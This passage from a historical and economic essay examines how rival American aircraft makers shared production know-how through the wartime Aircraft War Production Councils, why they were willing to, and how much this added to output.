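Midway is more plausible. The battle began on 4 June, and the American carriers left Pearl Harbor for it in late May. An aircraft that Douglas completed in April could have reached them. But the Navy had many Dauntlesses before the council began, so the borrowed wire could have affected only some of the aircraft at Midway, if any.

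The Chamber may instead have meant only that the Dauntless as a type played a key role in both battles, which is true but has little to do with the wire. Or North American may have supplied the wire before March 1942, in which case the council had nothing to do with it. The El Segundo plant and North American's factory stood close together beside what is now Los Angeles International Airport, so a stock clerk could have arranged the loan by telephone without the council. The loan itself is believable, but the link to the two battles is weak evidence of what the council achieved, especially as the Chamber was asking the government for money when it told the story.

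### Comparing workforces

The companies also let surveyors compare how they used their workers. One survey counted each plant's employees under 21 headings, such as transport, shipping and plant protection. The surveyors then drew a chart for each company, with a curve showing how far it was above or below the average of all the companies in each department.

For example, if the average plant had 20 transport workers for every thousand employees and one company had 30, that company would stand well above the line. The Chamber's brief includes a real chart of this kind, for a company that used more people than average for transport, communications and saving materials, and fewer for shipping and plant protection. The Chamber suggested that the company look into the first three departments, and that other companies might learn from the last two.

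Such a chart gave managers a reason to investigate and some idea of which other company to ask, but it contained little know-how itself. It could show that a company employed unusually few people in shipping, but not how it managed with so few. A company could also have a good reason for being above the average. One with buildings scattered across a city, for example, needs more drivers than one with a single large factory.

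After a survey, each company received recommendations. According to the Chamber, one plant followed a recommendation to cut a department's staff by 39 per cent. The Chamber did not say which department it was, how many people worked there, or whether the department continued to do the same work afterwards.

The industry also widely adopted what it called the labour dispatch system. When a parts shortage left workers in one department idle, the company sent them to another department that needed help. One plant credited the system with saving more than a million man-hours in 1943, about what 400 people would work in a year at 48 hours a week. The method was simple enough for a company to copy after a short conversation, but the Chamber did not say where it began or whether the council spread it.

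The dispatch system moved workers within one company. The Chamber did not describe any lending of workers between members of the West Coast council. The Consolidated crew that went to the Douglas plant were still Consolidated's employees doing Consolidated's work. With every factory in the region short of staff, a company might well have been slower to lend a skilled toolmaker than a press it was not using at night. The East Coast council did work out a plan for exchanging engineers' working hours, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's year book. The plan grew out of an experiment in which the Glenn L. Martin Company used engineers employed by the Otis Elevator Company. It let companies that had too little work for their engineers keep them and still put them to use.

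### What the companies held back

The Chamber's own accounts suggest that the sharing had limits, although it told the government in 1944 that "competition and secret processes are out for the duration". There is no known list of reports that a company refused to supply, and no known complaint from one member that another was hiding something. But the Chamber had little reason to publish such a complaint.

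Douglas's conditions on its aerodynamic data are the clearest example. Under the terms the Chamber described, a company had no right to the data for a post-war airliner. The Chamber set a similar limit on its own work. One of its departments was studying the industry's post-war problems, but only those "not of a competitive nature", according to the Aerospace Industries Association's year book. Although the department belonged to the Chamber and not to the council, this limit shows that aircraft companies working together in 1942 expected to be rivals again and had begun to separate the subjects they could discuss from those they could not.

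The companies also seem to have kept the design of complete aircraft to themselves. In the brief where it praised their cooperation, the Chamber emphasised that private companies had designed every successful American warplane. Its examples included the Liberator, the Mustang and the Lightning, which three different council members had designed. None of the committees was responsible for designing an aircraft. A company could get another's report on a joint, an alloy or a wing section, but there is no sign that it could get plans for the other's next fighter through the council.

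Staffing figures may also have been sensitive. The Chamber's chart did not name the company, but this does not show that the members hid their names from one another, since the Chamber may have wanted to spare the company embarrassment in front of government officials who were reviewing its profits. If members did hide their names, a manager who saw that some company ran its shipping department with fewer people would have had to ask the surveyors to put him in touch with it.

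The card index would also have missed know-how that nobody had written up, because it covered only reports. The companies supplied the information for the index themselves, so one of them could have left out its most valuable report without its rivals knowing there was anything to ask for. The Chamber's claim that the index listed all of each company's reports therefore depends on the companies' honesty, and nothing in its accounts suggests that anyone checked.

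Better evidence may survive at the Truman Library, which has monthly reports from the Production Division's committees starting in December 1942, along with files on aluminium, surplus stock and labour surveys. If the engineering committee recorded requests as well as exchanges, a historian could see which reports the companies asked for but did not get. The library's folder list includes no committee reports from the council's first nine months, when the companies were least used to trusting one another and probably most cautious.

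## The East Coast and national councils, 1942–1945

In October 1942, seven months after the West Coast council began, eight aircraft makers in the East formed the Aircraft War Production Council, East Coast, Inc. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's year book for 1943, the council's purpose was to exchange information "on all phases of aircraft manufacture" with the West Coast council and other industry groups. The eastern companies therefore expected from the start to trade know-how with companies in California as well as with one another.

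The founders were Aviation Corporation, Bell, Brewster, Curtiss-Wright, Fairchild, Glenn L. Martin, Republic and the Eastern Aircraft Division of General Motors. Eastern Aircraft's membership is surprising, because before the war the aircraft companies had opposed even small trial orders that would have let car makers learn the business. Eastern built Grumman's Wildcat fighter under licence in factories that had made cars and car parts. By October 1942 it was already an aircraft maker, and the other seven could no longer keep it out of the industry by withholding what they knew.

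The presidents of the member companies sat on the board. Seven committees under the board handled production, engineering, materials, plant defence, field service, industrial relations and public relations.

### Who stayed out

In March 1943 five makers of engines and propellers joined the council: Wright Aeronautical, Lycoming, Ranger, American Propeller and Curtiss-Wright's Propeller Division. The council could now deal with engine and propeller problems, but it gained no new rivals because all five belonged to companies that were already members.

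Some large eastern companies had still not joined. Harr ranks Grumman tenth and the Chance Vought division of United Aircraft thirteenth among wartime airframe makers by the weight they built from 1940 to 1944, but neither was a founder. United's engine division, Pratt & Whitney, and its propeller division, Hamilton Standard, were not among the companies that joined in March 1943 either. By Harr's figures, Pratt & Whitney and its licensees built almost half of the engine horsepower for combat aircraft and large transports. The two leading American engine designers, Pratt & Whitney and its rival Wright, were therefore not exchanging know-how through the council in early 1943.

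The reasons are unknown. Grumman's Long Island factory was only a few miles from Republic's, so distance cannot explain its absence. Grumman was already teaching Eastern Aircraft to build its fighters, and it may have had no engineers to spare for committees. United may have wanted to protect its secrets, since its Hamilton Standard division had said in 1940 that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. But United did not oppose working with rivals in general. Its vice-chairman, Eugene Wilson, also chaired the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, according to the Chamber's newsletter, Planes (1944).

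A company also lost less by staying out of the East Coast council because the council gave the information its committees gathered to any outsider who asked. Grumman, for example, could have written to ask what the engineering committee had learned about a substitute alloy. But it would have missed the committee's discussion, and it would have had to know that the information existed.

Chance Vought probably joined later. The Truman Library lists folders for thirteen aircraft companies among the national council's papers, and Chance Vought is the only one that had not helped found a regional council. There is no folder for Grumman. The Chamber said in 1944 that almost the whole industry belonged to a council, which suggests that most of the absentees had joined by then, but it did not name them.

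### Borrowed engineers and shared servicemen

The eastern factories were scattered from Baltimore to Buffalo, too far apart for most of them to send a crew to a rival's press for the night. This may be why the year book describes the eastern companies lending test equipment and making better use of engineers, but has no story like the one about Consolidated's wing ribs.

The East Coast council's plan for exchanging engineers' working hours came out of Martin's experiment with the Otis Elevator Company. Martin, in Baltimore, needed more engineers than it had, and Otis evidently had some to spare. Martin sent its own engineering supervisors to Otis's offices in New York to guide the Otis engineers in doing the work it needed, rather than hiring them or moving them to Baltimore. Competent engineers who had spent their careers on lifts could do stress calculations and drawings, but they would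 have needed the supervisors to explain how an aircraft company saves weight and how parts should be drawn for its factory.

Martin risked little, because Otis did not compete with it. An exchange between two aircraft companies would have been riskier, because a Republic engineer who spent six months drawing parts for a new Curtiss-Wright fighter would have returned to Republic knowing a great deal about it. The year book does not record how many engineers the companies exchanged under the plan, or whether any of them worked for a direct rival.

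Aircraft makers sent servicemen to the combat zones to help keep their aircraft flying, and the council's service committee arranged for men from different companies to help one another with aircraft of any type. If Republic's man at an airfield had more damaged Thunderbolts than he could handle, Bell's man was supposed to help. Bell's man would have learned how a rival built its fighter and which parts gave trouble, much of which no company would have put in a report. Republic had little reason to mind, since the Thunderbolt was already in service and the air force wanted it repaired. The committee also wrote manuals on how servicemen should conduct themselves on and off duty.

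The industrial relations committee worked to stop companies from "pirating" one another's employees. In peacetime, hiring a rival's foreman was one of the surest ways to get unwritten know-how. The companies were therefore restricting the movement of know-how through hiring even as they made it easier to exchange on paper. The government had reason to approve, because a factory that lost its foreman in the middle of an order might miss its schedule. But an agreement not to hire one another's workers can also hold down wages, and in peacetime it might have drawn antitrust scrutiny.

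The amounts of know-how exchanged within the two councils are hard to compare because the year book gives the number of confidential reports exchanged in California but no figure for the East.

### The national council and its work in Washington

In spring 1943 six eastern executives took the train to California to set up a national council with the western companies. They included Guy Vaughan of Curtiss-Wright, Glenn Martin and Larry Bell. Time magazine reported that the council aimed to cut "production red tape" for the whole industry. Its by-laws are dated 13 April 1943.

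The national council coordinated the regional councils without replacing them. The Truman Library has a file on a joint meeting of the East and West Coast councils, and separate files of Washington bulletins for each coast. It also lists a folder named "Central Aircraft Council", which suggests a third regional group, perhaps for the many aircraft plants built in the Midwest during the war, but little else is known about it.

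Much of the red tape concerned metal. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect during 1943, the War Production Board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies that bought weapons, and each agency divided its share among its contractors. An aircraft company had to say months ahead how much of each metal it would need. If a form required figures that no aircraft company kept, a national council could raise the problem once for all of them, where otherwise a dozen companies might each write to Washington. The East Coast council's materials committee was already trying to simplify the government's reports and questionnaires, and the national council kept a file on an advisory committee for the same purpose.

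The council's most important contact was the Aircraft Production Board, the part of the War Production Board that oversaw the aircraft programme. Charles E. Wilson, a former president of General Electric, chaired the Aircraft Production Board. The council and the board met on 13 and 14 May 1943, a month after the council adopted its by-laws. The council filed the meeting's papers under materials, so the supply of metal was probably high on the agenda. It also kept files on the board's other meetings.

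The council's papers include eight of the government's working schedules for aircraft production. If the council passed them on, each member could see how many aircraft its rivals were due to deliver and when. In peacetime a company would have guarded its delivery plans closely, but in 1943 the government was setting the schedules and competing companies used the same suppliers. A company that knew a rival's output was about to double could therefore expect a shortage of parts such as landing gear.

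### How far the councils became a lobby

The national council seems to have spent more effort on getting workers, metal and workable rules from the government than on passing know-how between companies. Nineteen of its subject folders are about manpower, including the draft, wage controls, housing and the ten-hour shift. Another dozen are about materials. Others cover cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, the government's contract cancellations, the companies' earnings and the Truman Committee. Few of the titles suggest technical know-how. A count of folders is a rough guide, however, because the council kept boxes of thick committee reports on production methods, and one such report could contain more know-how than several folders of letters.

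The councils probably wrote some of their reports to persuade officials and the public. Some have titles that read like arguments, such as "Manpower as a Limiting Factor on Airplane production". Another report sets out how much housing Southern California needed for its plants to meet their schedules. A report on the region's transport problems came with a speaker's kit, which companies would not have needed to share know-how with each other.

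Still, the same work could serve both purposes. A manpower survey showed each company where it used more people than its rivals did, and the combined figures could show the draft authorities how many skilled men the industry needed to keep. The East Coast council used its absenteeism survey this way. Its public relations committee collected the data, and the council then met with the Army, the Navy and several civilian agencies to plan a national campaign against absenteeism.

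The Chamber did most of the open lobbying of Congress. In 1944 it asked for lenient treatment in the review of wartime profits and gave senators a plan for reconversion, the return of war factories to peacetime business. AIA's *The Aircraft Industry Prepares for the Future* put the number of aircraft workers at about 2.1 million, nearly half of them employed by subcontractors and suppliers. Many of these workers would lose their jobs when the orders stopped. Planes (1945) reported that Donald Douglas and Eugene Wilson, in their statements marking victory in Europe in May 1945, called for prompt action on reconversion, including the disposal of war surpluses.

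Many of the same companies backed both bodies. The presidents of Consolidated Vultee and Fairchild, both council members, appeared before the senators on the Chamber's behalf. The national council kept its own file on reconversion and post-war planning, but there is no sign that it campaigned publicly on the subject. It seems to have dealt mainly with the departments running the war and left profits and the post-war market to the Chamber.

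### The end of the councils in 1945

The need for the councils began to fade before the war ended. In its 1944 brief on profits, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce wrote that production was at a record high, employment had levelled off and the government had started to cut orders. As its orders shrink, a company has less need to use a rival's idle press and more reason to think about its next design.

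Exchange of know-how may have slowed from about this time, though the evidence is thin. The Truman Library has reports on committee work for most of 1943, but for only seven months of 1944 and four of 1945, the last being August. The other reports may simply be lost. The national council's office does not appear to have wound down early, since its payment vouchers fill about one folder a month until September 1945.

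Japan announced its surrender on 14 August 1945. Six days later Aviation Week (1945), then called *Aviation News*, reported that the aircraft war councils had ended and that the Aircraft Industries Association had taken over the leading role in peacetime. The Association was the Chamber, renamed in 1945 according to the HathiTrust digital library's catalogue. The companies had probably agreed in advance to close the councils when the war ended, since they could hardly have arranged all this in six days. Winding up the national council as a corporation took longer, and it was still paying bills in December.

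By then the companies' main business had collapsed. Planes (1946) gave military production as 7,530 aircraft in March 1945 and 252 in December, a fall of nearly 97 per cent. Each company depended on winning a few orders with its next design, as it had in 1938.

### What outlived them

The companies could not take back the know-how they had shared, and there is no record that they returned or destroyed one another's reports. The card index could also have survived, because the Pacific Aeronautical Library, which ran it, was separate from the council. It is unknown how long the library maintained the index, or what happened to the collection the West Coast council had been building for itself. The national council's papers went to the Truman Library, but their folder list shows no set of the companies' technical reports.

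Joint work on standards continued because the councils had never run it. The Chamber ran the National Aircraft Standards Committee during the war and kept it afterwards. *AIA Organization and Functions*, an undated Aircraft Industries Association booklet probably from the 1950s, describes the committee as still issuing standards for parts, materials and processes.

The booklet also describes an Aircraft Research and Testing Committee, through which companies exchanged technical data and jointly tested new structures, materials and processes. Its purpose was to keep company laboratories from duplicating work unnecessarily. The West Coast council's engineering committee had done much the same. The association also had committees for manufacturing methods, materials, spare parts and accounting, all of which the West Coast council had covered. Its western and eastern regions had separate executive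 committees.

The association may have copied some of this from the councils, but nothing in the booklet links any of it to them. The Chamber had its own programme for exchanging engineering and research data by 1942, so the post-war exchange could have developed from that instead. The post-war exchange was probably narrower, since there is no sign that companies still did emergency jobs for one another at cost or listed all their confidential reports for rivals.

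Rivalry returned when orders collapsed, but how quickly secrecy returned is less clear. *Aviation Week* expected the wartime teamwork to continue, but this was a guess made within a week of the surrender. Douglas had offered its aerodynamic data only until the end of the war, which suggests that secrecy returned quickly, at least for the most valuable know-how. No known document shows a company granting or refusing a rival's request in the autumn of 1945.

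Some of the shared know-how soon became much less useful. Harr wrote that much of the industry's wartime experience "went for naught", because in the 1950s the companies stopped mass-producing aircraft and built small numbers of far more powerful weapons. A faster way to rivet a bomber's wing was of little use to a company building a few dozen missiles. By then the companies needed know-how about jets, rockets and electronics, most of which they had developed after the councils closed.

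## Why rival companies were willing to share

From 1942 to 1945, the aircraft companies gave know-how to firms they had competed with before the war and expected to compete with again. Economists have found rivals doing this in other industries, mostly in peacetime and without government pressure. Their work gives a fairly simple rule for when sharing benefits a company, which helps show what the war changed for the aircraft companies.

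### Ironmasters and steel mills

The economic historian Robert Allen (1983), in *Collective invention*, described an early case of such sharing among iron makers in Cleveland, a district in north-east England. Between 1850 and 1875 they found that taller furnaces and hotter blasts of air saved fuel. Some companies that built new furnaces reported the designs and results to engineering societies and in print, where competitors could read them. Allen found this hard to explain, because if everyone could make iron more cheaply, the price would fall, and so would the income of the company that had shared the information. He suggested that some firms wanted credit more than money, that the secrets may have been impossible to keep, or that openness may have been profitable in special circumstances.

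*Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), reworked from an article he published the year before, studies American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. Von Hippel and his students interviewed managers at eleven of the roughly forty producers. Ten of the eleven traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Typically, an engineer with a problem telephoned someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer helped if the information was not vital to his own company and the caller seemed likely to help in return. Some mills also trained a rival's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

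The know-how could be worth a good deal. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986) mentions a mill that claimed a 98 per cent yield of good steel tubing from the same equipment that gave a French competitor only 75 per cent.

The eleventh mill, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the others. He had added it to his sample because other managers named it as the exception. The managers who did trade know-how insisted they were not giving it away. They expected help in return, though nobody kept a tally, and they did not trade with companies that had nothing to offer. Von Hippel suspected that Allen's iron makers had done much the same, publishing what had lost its value and sharing the rest only with people who could help them in return.

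### The condition for sharing

Von Hippel modeled this with two quantities. R is what a company earns from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR is the extra it earns while the rival does not have it. One minimill, for example, earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a particular shape. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

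Suppose two companies each have one such piece of know-how, of equal value. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. If they swap, each has two pieces but exclusive use of neither, so each earns 2R. They gain from swapping if R is greater than ΔR. So a company shares when what it expects to receive is worth more than the business it expects to lose.

But a company that takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing back earns 2R + ΔR, while the rival earns only R. This makes the exchange a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The usual solution is for the companies to deal with each other repeatedly, so that one that cheats this month gets no help next month.

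An example with invented numbers shows how the war could change a company's incentive to share. Companies A and B build competing aircraft, and each has discovered a faster way to make one part. In peacetime, each method saves any company that uses it $100,000 a year. If only one company has the method, it can also underbid its rival, and the orders it wins are worth another $150,000.

In wartime, the government orders more aircraft than companies A and B can build. It repays their costs and pays a fee of $4,000 per aircraft, so any cost savings from the method now go to the government. But the method also frees enough workers to finish ten more aircraft a year, which brings in $40,000 in fees. Keeping the method from the rival is worth only $5,000, because it only slightly improves the chance of winning a future contract.

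| What the two companies do | A's yearly gain in peacetime | A's yearly gain in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their methods secret | $250,000 | $45,000 |
| Both share | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Only B shares | $350,000 | $85,000 |
| Only A shares | $100,000 | $40,000 |

Both companies do better by keeping their secrets in peacetime and by sharing them in wartime. The know-how earns them less in wartime, but the business they risk by sharing it has shrunk by much more. The incentive to cheat is also much smaller. A company that takes know-how without giving any gains $150,000 over honest sharing in peacetime, but only $5,000 in wartime.

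Normal competition does not always rule out sharing. If exclusive use of the method won only $40,000 of extra business in peacetime, each company would gain $140,000 by keeping its know-how secret and $200,000 by swapping it. Von Hippel thought most know-how was minor in this way, since a competent rival could work it out with some time and money.

The model leaves out the time it takes to explain know-how. In the wartime case, a swap adds $35,000 to each company's earnings, so it is not worthwhile if it takes engineering time worth more than that. Aircraft engineers were very scarce in 1942. This may be one reason the companies exchanged so many finished reports, which took little time to hand over.

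### Full order books

Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, argue that a rival often takes little business from a company that shares its know-how when something limits how fast companies can expand. In the American cotton industry from 1817 to 1833, for example, mills with power looms competed mainly with more expensive cloth from handloom weavers and Britain. Few mechanics and managers knew how to build and run the new looms, so the mills could not grow fast enough to take the whole market. Each mill could therefore sell all its cloth at a good price even when rival mills improved their looms.

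Mechanics in the industry shared freely during those years. William Gilmour, who designed the loom that most mills eventually used, let another mechanic have his drawings for $10. By 1833 power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth, and the mills had to compete with one another. Extensive sharing of designs then seems to have stopped, and inventors patented the main improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

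Unlike cloth makers, who sold in a market, the aircraft companies sold to a government under contract, but they faced a similar limit on output. Their plants were short of workers and parts more than of machines. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used the monthly reports that every airframe plant sent to the army's air arm to compare the hours people worked with the hours possible if the plant ran its busiest shift around the clock. By this measure, the typical plant reached 52 per cent of capacity at the end of 1942, against about 35 per cent in normal times. Many machines were therefore idle at night, like the Douglas press that Consolidated borrowed.

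Orders also depended less on efficiency than they had before the war. According to Ilzetzki, the government decided how many bombers, fighters and transports to buy based on military strategy. A bomber maker therefore did not lose orders when a fighter maker learned to rivet faster. Within each type, however, the government tended to give orders to the plants it expected to deliver soonest, so Lockheed could lose orders by helping another fighter maker. That risk was small while both companies had more orders than they could fill.

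The companies still competed for new designs, and they seem to have withheld know-how about their next aircraft. Aerospace engineers described a similar practice to von Hippel's team in the 1980s. They normally shared most know-how with rivals, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and started again once someone had won it.

Some secrets were also worth less because other companies already knew them. In von Hippel's model, the value of keeping know-how from one more company (ΔR) falls as more companies learn it. The government had already arranged for Douglas and Vega to learn how Boeing built the B-17, and for car makers to learn how to build engines and airframes. In its 1944 brief, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce complained that aircraft companies had "tutored" the car makers, who were then allowed reasonable profits on the work while the aircraft companies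 were not. A company had less reason to hide a riveting method from Northrop if General Motors was going to learn it anyway. But shared designs can explain only part of the exchange, since the council also included companies outside the B-17 pool.

If full order books were the main reason for sharing, the companies should have shared less once the government began to cut orders in 1944. The few surviving committee reports from that year give weak evidence that they did. But the war ended so soon afterwards that the effect of shrinking orders is hard to separate from that of approaching peace.

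### Repaid costs and capped profits

Most aircraft contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, and by the end of the war the law limited the companies' margin to 4 per cent, according to Ilzetzki. A company on such a contract could not raise its profit on an aircraft by building it more cheaply than a rival, so it had less to gain from keeping a production method to itself.

The government also had two ways of taking profit back. One was an excess-profits tax on whatever a company earned above its normal level, which was low for aircraft companies because they had earned little in the tax's base years, 1936 to 1939. The other was renegotiation, in which officials reviewed profits afterward and took back what they judged excessive. They had no fixed formula and could weigh a company's circumstances. Congress passed the renegotiation law on 28 April 1942, a month after the West Coast council's founding,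 so the law cannot have prompted the council and can only have made it less costly for companies to keep sharing.

Aircraft makers' profit margins appear to have been thin, by the industry's own figures. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce reported that after taxes and renegotiation, Grumman kept 2.4 per cent of its 1942 sales as profit and United Aircraft 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent at General Motors and 13.8 per cent at the chemical company du Pont. The Chamber published these figures to argue for gentler renegotiation of the companies' 1943 profits, so it had good reason to choose comparisons that made aircraft profits look small. But Ilzetzki also concludes that most aircraft makers had lower profit margins during the war than before or after it.

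A company with a low margin on sales can still make a large profit. The Chamber quoted a Harvard study that found that the average aircraft company had increased its production twentyfold in three years. A company that kept 8 per cent of $10 million in sales before the war would have earned $800,000. If its sales rose to $200 million and it kept 2.4 per cent, it would earn $4.8 million, six times as much. The government had paid for much of the new factory space, so the owners did not need to invest nearly twenty times as much money. The Chamber compared profits with sales but did not give the return on the owners' capital, which might have been much higher.

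In explaining why rivals shared, who gained from an improvement matters more than the level of profit, and the evidence on it is clearer. The Chamber boasted that the price of a C-54, Douglas's four-engine transport, had fallen from $390,000 in 1942 to $208,000 in 1944. However much of this drop came from better methods, the government kept a large part of the saving.

### Why learn to build more cheaply?

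Capped profits would not by themselves explain why companies shared their methods. If a company could not profit from cutting its own costs, it had little financial reason to protect its methods, but it also had little reason to want anyone else's. In the wartime example, if renegotiation took back the whole $40,000 in extra fees, the company would gain nothing by learning the rival's method.

Costs still mattered somewhat. Not every contract was cost-plus, and a company with a fixed price kept any savings at least until renegotiation. Government auditors could also refuse to repay costs they thought improper. The Chamber said that companies often had to spend money before they knew what the auditors would accept, which was dangerous for firms with so little capital. According to the Harvard study, at the end of 1942 the average aircraft company had only $1.09 in cash, stock and money owed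 to it for every dollar it had to pay within a year, compared with $2.20 in other industries.

Efficiency might also help a company at renegotiation. The Chamber's brief listed lower costs, good use of manpower and the councils' cooperation among the reasons for letting companies keep more of their 1943 profits. A manager might have hoped for such a reward in 1942 but could not have counted on it, because officials were free to ignore the argument. It would help to know which asked for more reports, companies that worked mostly at fixed prices or those that worked mostly on a cost-plus basis, but nobody seems to have compared them.

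### Too few workers and a schedule to meet

Labour shortages and delivery schedules better explain why the companies wanted the know-how. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimbursed a company's wages, but that did not give the company more riveters. If a new method saved a thousand hours of work, the company could use those hours on the next aircraft.

Production workers in the typical airframe plant were already working nearly 50 hours a week in 1942, Ilzetzki found, and hiring more people was difficult. The government had frozen wages at their March 1942 level and had to approve any increase, so a company could not freely outbid its neighbours for workers. Ilzetzki (2024) notes in an online appendix to a later version of *Learning by Necessity* that most aircraft plants were in areas the War Manpower Commission placed in the two tightest of its four classes of labour market.

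The labour shortage lasted well into 1943. In August, Aviation Week (1943) reported that the draft authorities had limited the call-up of aircraft workers on the Pacific Coast until October. Output in July had barely exceeded June's, which the magazine attributed partly to labour turnover, absenteeism and poor housing. In December, by the Chamber's count, seven West Coast companies hired 11,275 people, equal to nearly 4 per cent of their workforce, all of whom had to learn the job.

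The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) found that workers left airframe plants less often than they left manufacturing jobs in general. But unlike most other manufacturers, aircraft companies had to multiply their output many times over, and they had to do it in the same few towns.

The companies could not easily hide poor performance. Each month they had to tell the army how many hours of direct labour had gone into the last aircraft they delivered. Officials checked these reports against the production schedules and often audited them. A cost-plus contract protected a manager's profits, but he still had to explain high labour hours and late deliveries.

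Ilzetzki's main finding also fits this motive. When demand for their aircraft rose, plants already working close to their limits increased their productivity more than other plants did. He found suggestive evidence that these plants were also more likely to adopt mass-production methods when they received large orders. Managers seem to have looked hardest for better methods when they had no other way to meet a schedule. This may explain why a busy production manager would have read a rival's report, though it does not show that managers got their methods from rivals.

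A shortage of workers could give a company a reason to want its neighbour to be more efficient. If Douglas needed fewer people to build each bomber, it might hire fewer from the towns where Lockheed was recruiting. Shortages of parts created the opposite incentive, since a faster neighbour would use up scarce landing gear sooner. There is no evidence that any manager reasoned like this, but the companies did pool their manpower surveys and negotiate together over the draft, so they evidently saw labour as partly a shared problem.

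### Neighbours, outsiders and patriotism

The companies still needed assurance that others would not take without giving. The West Coast council's frequent committee meetings often brought the same people together, so an engineer who turned down every request would soon have had trouble getting answers himself. In theory, such cooperation breaks down when everyone knows which meeting will be the last, because nobody can punish cheating afterward. In 1942 nobody knew when the war would end, so a promise to share "for the duration" limited the commitment to wartime but gave it no known end date.

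The council, however, was more generous than von Hippel's steel mills, which helped those who could help them back. Douglas and Ryan were both founders of the West Coast council, although Douglas did far more research than little Ryan and can hardly have expected an equal return. The two regional councils also helped outsiders, and Douglas did not limit its offer of aerodynamic data to members. A company that cared only about getting fair value back would not have agreed to all this.

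Patriotism can explain only part of the extra generosity. Many managers must have believed, as the Chamber claimed, that people would die if a bomber was delayed, and patriotism probably also made it embarrassing to refuse a reasonable request. But a purely patriotic company would have had no reason to limit the use of its data to wartime, and Grumman and United Aircraft were presumably as patriotic as the other companies when they stayed out of the East Coast council in its first months.

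It is also doubtful that companies had to share know-how to get orders. Those two companies were both major producers, so if the government penalised either of them for not joining the council, it did not do so severely. The industry's old fear of losing work to the car makers may have encouraged the aircraft companies to form a council, but each would still have been tempted to leave most of the sharing to the others.

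### The business they expected after the war

Everyone expected the wartime orders to end. By 1944 the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce was warning that the industry might be "producing itself out of business", with 14,000 transport planes likely to be available by the end of the year, including at least five years' supply of C-54s. Airlines would buy new aircraft only if they were clearly better than these, and the Chamber estimated that developing one large airliner would cost about $15 million.

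The companies had a lot at stake, especially Douglas. Its DC-3 made up more than 80 per cent of the new aircraft that airlines put into service between its introduction in 1936 and 1941, according to Jaworski and Smyth's *Shakeout in the Early Commercial Airframe Industry* (2018). From the end of the war until 1955, only Boeing, Convair, Douglas, Lockheed and Martin sold airliners in any number, and all five had built large bombers. Convair, the new name for the merged Consolidated and Vultee, averaged half of one per cent of the market from 1931 to 1947 and nearly 19 per cent from then until 1964.

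So Douglas had sat on committees with Convair, which would soon compete for its best customers. There is no evidence that Convair's airliners owed anything to Douglas's reports. Jaworski and Smyth attribute the bomber makers' success to their military work, which had made them better at absorbing and using new technical knowledge. If they are right, much of the lasting advantage lay in a company's experienced engineers, and a rival could not get it from a report. But engineers with that ability would also have made better use of any reports they received.

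A company worried about the post-war market should have held back know-how that would still be valuable then, and the record fits this fairly well. The companies shared methods such as better ways to organise thousands of new riveters more readily than the designs of complete aircraft, and those methods would be of little use to a company building forty airliners a year. Douglas's aerodynamic data fits less well, since good wing data would stay useful for years and the company could hardly enforce its wartime limit.

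The founders may also have given the post-war market less weight in spring 1942 than the Chamber did two years later. The Allies were losing in the Pacific, peace was years away, and nobody could predict what airlines would want after the war, while a missed delivery would bring trouble within weeks.

### The conditions that best fit the evidence

The evidence supports these conditions best, roughly in order of strength:

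1. Each company had more orders than it could fill, so a rival that learned from it could take little of its business.
2. Each company had to meet a demanding schedule without being able to hire all the workers and engineers it needed, so better methods were valuable even when the government repaid its costs.
3. Most of the know-how was cheap to pass on, and a competent rival could have worked it out in time.
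4. The companies could keep back what mattered most for future competition, above all the designs of their next aircraft.
5. The same companies dealt with one another every month, with no known end date, so a company that only took could expect to lose their help.
6. The government capped profits and took much of the benefit of lower costs, which made secrecy less valuable but did not by itself give the companies a reason to share.

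## How much the sharing added to aircraft production

The aircraft industry measured its efficiency in direct man-hours, meaning hands-on factory labour, per pound of airframe. In its 1944 brief on wartime profits, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce quoted a West Coast council report that the figure had fallen from 1.67 in January 1943 to 0.87 in December, a drop of 48 per cent.

The Chamber needed a large gain in efficiency during 1943 to support its case on profits. It described the fall as the cumulative effect of efforts to use manpower better. A company could make many of those efforts alone, so even the Chamber did not credit the whole fall to shared know-how. The figures also start ten months after the council's founding, so they can't show how efficiency changed from the period before it.

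The Chamber also did not explain how the council had counted the hours. Ilzetzki found that outside plants' share of the labour on an aircraft rose from about 10 to 30 per cent at the median airframe plant after Pearl Harbor. If the council counted the weight of a wing tip made by another factory but not the hours that factory spent on it, its members would have looked more efficient than they were.

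### What the learning curve predicts

Labour per aircraft normally falls as a maker builds more of them, whether or not anyone shares know-how. T. P. Wright, who later helped run the War Production Board's Aircraft Branch, published this pattern in 1936, when he was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright. Economists call it the learning curve. In the form given by Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, it is

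h = aYᵇ

Here h is the labour hours needed for one aircraft, Y is the total number built so far, a is the hours for the first one, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply the curve falls. Each time Y doubles, the hours are multiplied by 2ᵇ. If b is −0.322, 2ᵇ is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the hours by 20 per cent. A company that spent 100,000 hours on its first aircraft would spend 80,000 on its second, 64,000 on its fourth and 51,200 on its eighth.

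On this curve, a 48 per cent fall requires the total number of aircraft built to grow more than sevenfold, or about 2.9 doublings (0.8^2.9 ≈ 0.52). By the Chamber's count, American companies built 74,149 military aircraft from 1940 to 1942 and another 85,946 in 1943, so the national total only slightly more than doubled that year. For that growth, the curve predicts a fall of about 22 per cent, from 1.67 hours to 1.30.

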